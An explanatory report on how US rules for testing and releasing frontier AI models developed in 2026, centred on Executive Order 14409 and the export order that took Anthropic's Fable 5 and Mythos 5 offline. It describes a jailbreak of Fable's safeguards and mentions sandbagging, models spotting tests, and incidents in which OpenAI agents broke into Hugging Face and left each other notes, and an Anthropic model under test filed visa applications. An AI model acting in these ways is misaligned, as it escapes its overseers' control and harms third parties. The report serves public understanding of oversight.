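# Should Congress or the President Set the Rules for Testing and Releasing Frontier AI Models?

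## What are frontier model evaluations, and who can make rules about them?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and xAI. Before putting a new model to use, a developer normally runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The United States has no federal statute on how developers must run these tests, and none written to let an official stop a release when the results are bad. Presidents have relied on orders, voluntary agreements and, in June 2026, an export directive to a single company. Congress could instead write the rules itself.

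"Most capable" is too vague for a law, so legislators have mostly defined frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals. Frontier laws in California and New York cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and only if the developer's annual revenue is at least $500 million. The European Union puts its heaviest duties on models above 10^25 operations, a tenth as much, and its regulators can also designate smaller ones. A developer can count operations in advance and know whether the law will apply, but a model's size is only loosely related to its danger. Governor Gavin Newsom of California gave that as a reason for vetoing an earlier bill in 2024, warning that small specialised models might be just as dangerous. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump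 signed in June 2026, uses a measure of capability, a classified benchmark of cyber skill, to determine which models it covers. Capability is more closely related to danger, but it is much harder for a developer to predict whether a model will be covered.

### What the tests look for

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a web browser. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". Failures are therefore hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, the testers may have prompted it badly, or the model may have performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A skill shown in the laboratory may also make little difference in practice. Uplift studies measure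 that difference by comparing how well people do a task with and without the model.

Behaviour needs its own tests because a model that can deceive its user may never do so. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls these tests propensity assessments and distinguishes them from capability assessments. Either kind could in principle examine a model's internal workings, but nearly all the useful ones examine outputs because nobody yet understands the internals well enough.

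Evaluations also test safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering out dangerous answers. Red teams, people who attack a model on purpose, look for jailbreaks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking as the use of prompts designed to bypass safeguards and draw out harmful content, such as instructions for building weapons. A jailbreak exposes a skill that the model already has but the developer tried to block, so its seriousness depends on what that skill is and how much of it the jailbreak makes available. Anthropic and the government disagreed about this in June 2026.

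A test result settles nothing until somebody has fixed a threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed, offers an example: a developer or government might treat substantial help with cyberattacks as an unacceptable risk. Who sets that line, and what follows when a model crosses it, are questions for law. (Whether the tests deserve this much weight is a further problem. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.)

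### How a model reaches its users

Deployment means putting a model to use, usually in stages. The developer's own staff use the model first, and Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about this stage. The developer may then give selected partners access, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The public gets access next, through an app or a connection that other companies' software can use. At every stage, the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, repair a safeguard or switch the model off.

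Some developers go further and publish the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and retrain it. Users can remove the safeguards fairly easily, and no one can recall the copies.

What a rule can achieve depends on when it applies. A rule that applies only at public release does not cover what happens inside the company. An order to withdraw a hosted model can work within hours, as it did in June 2026, but the same order would do almost nothing about weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

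### Five forms of rule

Three federal bodies do much of the government's work on frontier model evaluations. The Commerce Department handles trade and industry and licenses exports of sensitive technology. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence and code-making agency, leads work on the classified benchmark under Order 14409. What any of them can require of a company depends on the legal form of the requirement.

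| Form | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How fast it arrives | How it ends | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Everyone within its terms | Usually months or years | A later statute, or a court ruling | Yes, for conflict with the Constitution |
| Regulation after public comment | An agency, under a statute | Everyone within its terms | Often years, faster under an exception | A new rulemaking, an act of Congress or a court ruling | Yes, for conflict with the statute, the Constitution or required procedure |
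| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; companies only where the president has a power that reaches them | Days or weeks | A new order, at once | Yes, though usually through a suit against the agency carrying it out |
| Directive to one company | An agency, under a statute | That company | At once | A further letter, or a court ruling | Depends on the statute; narrow for export controls |
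| Voluntary agreement | An agency and a developer | Only those who sign, and loosely | As soon as both agree | Either side can usually leave | Little to review |

Regulation is the slow option because the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then publishes a final rule, which waits at least 30 days before taking effect, or 60 if it is a major rule. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that 16 rules took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. The sample is small and the figure is old.

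Agencies can also avoid the delay in some cases. They may skip advance comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, and rules on military or foreign affairs are exempt. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) looked at 116 major rules that agencies issued between 2013 and 2025 without proposing them first, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of them. Congress can also waive the procedure, as it did for pandemic loans to small businesses. Agencies therefore need not take years to fill in the details of a standard set by Congress, if Congress writes a faster procedure into the act.

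A president can issue an executive order quickly, and a later president can revoke it just as quickly. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) traces the history of a notice about union membership that federal contractors had to post at work. George H. W. Bush ordered it in 1992, and Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993. George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in 2009. A developer planning several years of training runs can't rely much on a rule that can be revoked this easily.

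A directive to one company is faster still. For AI, the relevant form is the "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Commerce sent Anthropic its letter on June 12, 2026 without interagency review. The responsible undersecretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that none was needed (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce can also loosen a directive quickly. By June 30 it had authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

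Court review is where this form differs most from an ordinary regulation. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section (2024) for export controls exempts them from the general law on rulemaking and from that law's provisions on judicial review. A company therefore cannot bring the usual complaint that an agency ignored the evidence or gave no proper reasons. It can still argue that the order exceeds the statute or violates the Constitution. A suit filed on June 23 argues that the statute and its regulations do not support the Anthropic order, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

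Voluntary agreements avoid most of these legal problems because nobody has to sign. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. The weakness of voluntary agreements is that a major developer can decline to take part, which leaves a gap in the government's coverage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies this weakness in the voluntary review under Order 14409.

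### Why a president needs an older law

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were hours from a national strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the country's defence, so he ordered his secretary of commerce to seize most of the steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On June 2, eight weeks after the order, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the president in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. et al. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Black wrote that a president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and Truman's order had neither basis. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them and called the procedure in one statute too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. That argument did not persuade the Court, but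 people who favour executive action on AI make a similar one today, that the procedure is too slow for the danger.

Courts now rely more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Richards explains that a president is strongest when acting with Congress's authorisation and weakest when acting against its will. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends heavily on circumstances.

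Congress has not legislated on the testing of frontier models, so a president who wants to compel a developer will usually look for a statute that Congress passed for another purpose. This is sometimes easy. In 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic. But the statute may not grant the power the president claims. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that a 1977 law on economic emergencies gave the president no power to impose tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*).

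The Anthropic order most likely rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress wrote with goods and technology in mind. Using it to control who may query a model on an American server was new. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible on its face but still wants Congress to set standards and define a process. Congress already shaped the present arrangement by passing the Act and choosing to exempt actions under it from most of the usual court review.

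### How much a rule demands, and when

The lightest kind of standard is a duty to disclose, and California's law works mainly this way. A developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. It must also disclose whether it used an outside evaluator, but it does not have to hire one.

A law can go further and require testing. The European Union requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them but lets them do it themselves, while Illinois requires an outside party. Industry has objected to outside evaluation, and according to CSIS, the California and New York bills both included a requirement for it that was dropped before they became law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, objects to companies that "grade their own homework". Unless the law also attaches a consequence to the result,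 a developer can run the test, get an alarming result and release the model anyway.

Under a duty to obtain approval, a developer may not deploy a model until an authority has found that it meets a standard. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Neither Order 14409 nor the state laws require such approval.

Rules can also differ in timing. A gate holds a model back until the developer has finished its tests or an authority has agreed to the release, while a recall withdraws the model after release. Gates delay every model, including harmless ones, and rely on tests that may miss problems. Recalls can draw on evidence from real use, but they come after people have already been exposed to any risks, and they disrupt customers who have built the model into their work. The June order acted as a recall. Only a gate is of much use for models whose weights are published.

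### Two yardsticks

Predictability means that developers and users can tell in advance what the law requires, who decides, by when, and how to appeal. A rule can be predictable even if it is strict or foolish. A lenient official with unlimited discretion is unpredictable because the leniency may end without warning.

Safety means that the system stops dangerous deployments in time and lets harmless ones through. An authority that blocked every release would stop every dangerous model, but it would also keep useful ones from the people who defend hospitals and power grids against attack. The two yardsticks can conflict. A secret letter may stop a real danger that no published rule covered, while a clear statutory checklist may let the same model through because it passed every item.

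## What have presidents done without a new law?

The first federal attempt to impose requirements on frontier developers was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which Trump had used to keep meat plants open. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training run, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of its red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The order did not give any official the power to stop a release.

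Trump had campaigned on repealing the order. He did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the reporting duty ended after less than fifteen months.

### Testing by agreement

The government's voluntary arrangements lasted longer. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, test major new models before and after public release. CAISI, part of NIST, now does this testing. On May 5, 2026, it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that voluntary testing makes coercive powers unnecessary and avoids the risk that officials will hold a model back to extract political concessions.

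According to the Congressional Research Service, the original agreements were limited because they left out some frontier developers and gave the public no view of the testing. The May agreements did much to fix the first problem, but the second got worse in June. Administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

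### The cancelled signing

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April alarmed officials, and by May the White House had an earlier, different version of that new order ready. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Trump pulled the draft after technology executives had already gathered for the ceremony. American Courant gives the date as May 21.

Accounts of the draft differ. New Kerala (2026) reports that CNN's sources described a voluntary review before release, but the website Tech Jacks Solutions lists a mandatory 90-day review, which OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted to cut to 14 days. The website also cites reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks lobbied Trump directly before he pulled the draft. The White House has confirmed none of this. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. It provides for a voluntary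 review of up to 30 days, which would give the labs most of what they wanted if the reports are right.

### How Order 14409 is meant to work

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is the part that matters for model releases. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a benchmark and a framework. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, has only a consulting role, and CAISI does not appear in the order.

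The benchmark is a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities. Officials also have to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to learn what the threshold is.

The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. On a strict reading, the director determines the threshold, but it is less clear who decides whether a particular model has crossed it. Most commentators assume the director does both.

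Participation is voluntary. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". This window comes before the release to partners, although news reports, including *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026), often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order does not limit how long partners may then have the model before its public release.

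The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let the people who run critical infrastructure find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have the same tool. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and attaches no consequence to a bad test result.

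Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". In it, he also asks several of them, including the NSA, to help companies secure their data centres. The NSA therefore judges how dangerous a model is while belonging to a group of agencies told to obtain the best models quickly. These aims don't have to conflict, but a civilian tester would not also be trying to obtain the models.

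### What the order disclaims

Section 3(c) of Trump's order provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Trump gave up little by including this limit. Just Security points out that the order invokes no existing statute, and that a mandatory scheme would not survive in court without one.

The disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5(a) preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, Commerce used its existing export control powers to take two Anthropic models offline. That was consistent with the wording of section 3(c), though it may have broken what developers took to be a promise.

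Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Presidents put this clause in most executive orders, but it matters more when companies are handing over their most valuable property. If officials keep a model for 45 days or let its details leak, the developer can't sue for breach of the order and would have to show that they broke some other law. The same applies to a hospital that wants to be a trusted partner or a citizen who wants to read the rules.

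### The framework nobody has published

An official told Axios that the administration finished the framework on time (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 the White House briefed a larger group, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

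It is less certain who has joined. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the White House announced no agreements and there is no public list of participants.

What outsiders know of the contents comes mostly from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) drew on several people briefed at the meetings, who described these terms:

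- A covered model is closed-source, has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework defines neither of the last two clearly.
- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are outside the framework.
- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees have limited access.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
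- Developers should submit models that are close to public release, rather than early versions.

If this is accurate, the framework differs from the order, which covered only cyber capabilities and made no exception for open models. The exception is hard to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release would do the most good for open models. A voluntary American process was never likely to attract Alibaba or DeepSeek, the Chinese developers whose open models worry Washington most, but it could have covered American companies that publish weights. Nolan found that some of those companies are unhappy too, because customers may come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

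The limits on staff access are more promising, since most proposals ignore what a developer does with a model before release, but the timing reduces some of the benefit. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests that involved an unreleased model. OpenAI's researchers traced the episode to early May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A review that begins shortly before launch would probably have missed that.

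The White House had not published its framework for testing AI models as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed questions outsiders could not answer in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

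### What happened to actual models

The government began reviewing releases before it had a framework. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that no administration had made such a request of an American developer before a launch. OpenAI agreed and on June 26 opened a limited preview instead of the general launch it had planned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". According to teiss, he accepted the case for extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

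Google followed on July 21, saying that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release.

GPT-6 Astra debuted in September, after the framework was complete. OpenAI had delayed it by some weeks to add safety testing, because it judged that Astra might reach the "critical" level in its own safety policy. At that level, a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers with full access to those skills included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get Astra within days of its debut, without its strongest cyber capabilities. This looks much like the sequence in Order 14409, but OpenAI may have been following its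 own policy, and the government's presence among the testers does not show whether officials reviewed Astra under the framework.

### Is it really voluntary?

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued in June that the order had set up "de facto" licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Conner for the progressive Center for American Progress, came to the same view in August. Conner's main evidence is that OpenAI did what the government asked two weeks after Commerce took Anthropic's models offline on June 12. Conner thinks a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to one person holding that power in secret. No public rule would stop an administration from naming one political party a trusted partner before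 an election and denying the other that status.

OpenAI describes its decision as voluntary. It called the preview a "short-term step" and the best path to wider availability while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear, since it also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a large customer. Still, a developer deciding whether to refuse now knows what the government was prepared to do to a competitor. Developers can legally decline the review, but doing so could be expensive. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies procurement, research funding and access to critical infrastructure programmes as other ways the government could press them to take part.

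### The case for secrecy, and its limits

The administration's argument is mostly about speed. Order 14409 opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and promises to work with industry to get the best and most secure technology to users quickly. Officials produced a framework in 60 days, while an ordinary regulation often takes years. They can presumably revise it as fast when a new model makes the old benchmark useless.

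Secrecy also has a real justification. A detailed public benchmark for offensive hacking would help attackers measure and improve their tools, and developers could train their models to do well on it. Companies will also share more if they trust officials to protect their designs.

These reasons support hiding the test questions, but they don't clearly justify hiding who decides, how long the decision takes or how a developer can contest it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official gave Axios only a weak reason for withholding the framework, saying the administration would not "broadcast" something to everyone merely because it was unclassified. On August 3, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, proposed a compromise in which the government would publish how officials classify models, whether independent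 experts take part and what appeal developers have, and put anything sensitive in a classified annex. They also warned that unpredictable limits on American models could push customers towards Chinese ones.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside could notice. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they take no money from the developers. They are less independent of the government, though. The Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, sponsors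 most of those on Liu's list, and the NSA itself sponsors one. Their review would be better at catching technical errors than at restraining an agency determined to reach a particular answer.

The Congressional Research Service has more practical concerns. The order contains no public definition of a covered frontier model and provides no new money. The Treasury is supposed to run a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, but it did not specifically request funds for it. Even if every major developer takes part, the review may miss dangerous models because 30 days is too short or because the criteria are too narrow, as the exclusion of open models suggests. Gathering sensitive details of every leading model in federal systems would also create an attractive target for spies.

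### From a framework to a pledge

At the end of September the White House added another voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its four points are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Microsoft, which has a CAISI agreement and attended the August briefing, did not sign. The White House calls the commitment "morally binding", meaning that no court will enforce it. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

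Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Trump's administration had revoked an earlier reporting duty less than two years before.

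*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the six companies accepted on December 3 for carrying out their pledges. By December 31, each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance. Each company writes its own standards, and its auditor can start work a month before they are due and has no deadline for finishing.

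## Why did Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, and was the order lawful?

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the Commerce Department ordered it to deny all foreign nationals access to them, and Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign. No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Commerce probably could restrict foreigners' access to the models' weights, but it had a much weaker case for restricting who may send the models questions, which was the restriction that led Anthropic to take both offline.

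### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets defenders look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic had repeatedly described models of this class as too dangerous for general release because of their hacking skills, so the case for selling Fable 5 depended heavily on its safeguards.

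Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy mentioned the problem on a scheduled call about something else and that White House officials sent him to Bessent. In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions says instead that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

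On Friday, June 12, senior officials spoke three times with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but failed to persuade him to withdraw Fable. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to a foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties.

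Americans could still lawfully use both models under the order. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone by about 10 pm. Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that Amodei called Lutnick that night to say the letter would force the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that is right, the government used a rule about foreigners to withdraw the models from everyone.

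### Did the 90-minute demand come before the letter?

Several accounts say officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, but they disagree about when. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and set the deadline then. The letter came more than four hours later. Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the export controls. The Decoder and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) say the deadline came with the letter.

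The earlier time, about 1 pm, is more likely. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes, which fits that time. A deadline running from 5:21 pm would have expired before 7 pm, three hours before users lost access, yet none of these accounts mentions a complaint that Anthropic was late. However, the evidence for the 1 pm call comes mainly from Anthropic's side.

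The difference matters because no export control on the models existed at 1 pm, so Anthropic was legally free to refuse. Commerce imposed the licence requirement only after Anthropic had refused. If the deadline came with the letter, Anthropic never had the chance to refuse before the requirement applied.

### The charge of recklessness

The administration objected to Anthropic's attitude as much as to the flaw. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. Sacks accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety and said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, a much graver description than Anthropic's. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings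 and that officials felt they had "proof".

Other officials, speaking anonymously, were angrier. In *They screwed us* (2026), one told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Another source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said that nothing would have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

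There is a sensible argument for a brief pause. Anthropic had spent two months publicly warning that Mythos was dangerous. When a respected partner reported a weakness in the safeguards, officials had only the company's word that it was minor. A pause of a few days would have let someone else check.

But the jailbreak may not have been the main reason. Albergotti reports that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, though it is unclear which group or how. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the *Washington Post*, describe an earlier quarrel over Project Glasswing. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean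 telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

This history would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use, even though the problem Amazon had reported was with Fable's safeguards. It would also explain why Commerce relied partly on a regulation about foreign military intelligence, which has little to do with whether a member of the public can get around a filter.

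Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, gave a third account at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but the administration has not published any results. About a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the letter, so the evaluation must have been quick or already under way.

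### A separate fight with the Pentagon

Some people suspected that the June order was revenge for an earlier dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk and told agencies to stop using its products. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order, but Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

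The two disputes are legally distinct. The Pentagon relied on procurement law, including a statute on supply chain risk, 10 U.S.C. 3252, which governs what the military buys, not whom Anthropic may serve. Judge Rita Lin struck down the supply chain risk designation on August 27, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She called the government's record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September, a divided appeals court panel in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a related case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither ruling decides whether the export order was lawful or shows why Lutnick signed it.

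### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the shutdown, argued that officials had mistaken a narrow jailbreak for a serious one. A universal jailbreak gives an attacker a wide range of the abilities a developer has tried to block, while a narrow one gives access to a specific behaviour and little else. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, despite thousands of hours of attempts by Anthropic, the US and British governments and private firms.

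Anthropic then tested other models and reported that less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws Fable had found. It also reported that every model it tried, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If this is correct, foreign attackers who were cut off from Fable could still use other models to get everything in the Amazon report.

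Fable's safeguards covered such ordinary work by design. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Because classifiers make mistakes, the company set them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, so that if an attacker gets a blocked request through, it will usually be a harmless one. Anthropic says that the requests Amazon's technique got through were of this harmless kind.

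Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at the company's request and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane.

Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government had not objected. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, reports that the American and British governments both reviewed the model before launch. No law required their approval, so officials could have changed their minds even after explicitly approving the release. Still, these accounts make the charge of recklessness harder to sustain.

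The published evidence favors Anthropic's account of the flaw. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but it named the models it used, so others can repeat the comparison. The government has published nothing that contradicts Anthropic. The comparison doesn't show how far the same technique would have gone against harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but outsiders have to take that largely on trust.

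Amodei argued more broadly that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a government that recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak would recall all of them. The administration didn't propose to do that. An official told Axios that only Mythos had crossed the bar for a national security threat, though nobody had told developers where that bar was. The official also said that future models at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

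### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington over the weekend. The talks involved CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury and two White House offices, and had stalled by Tuesday. The US official who spoke to Axios said that Anthropic at first wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and asked for more.

The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is consistent with the official's account, since strong safeguards can still have a gap, but it makes a worldwide recall look like a heavy response.

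The Commerce Department eased its controls in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, or to let its own foreign employees use it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reproduces the wording. The controls on Fable stayed in place for four more days. Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards, because officials could vet a list of organisations but not the public.

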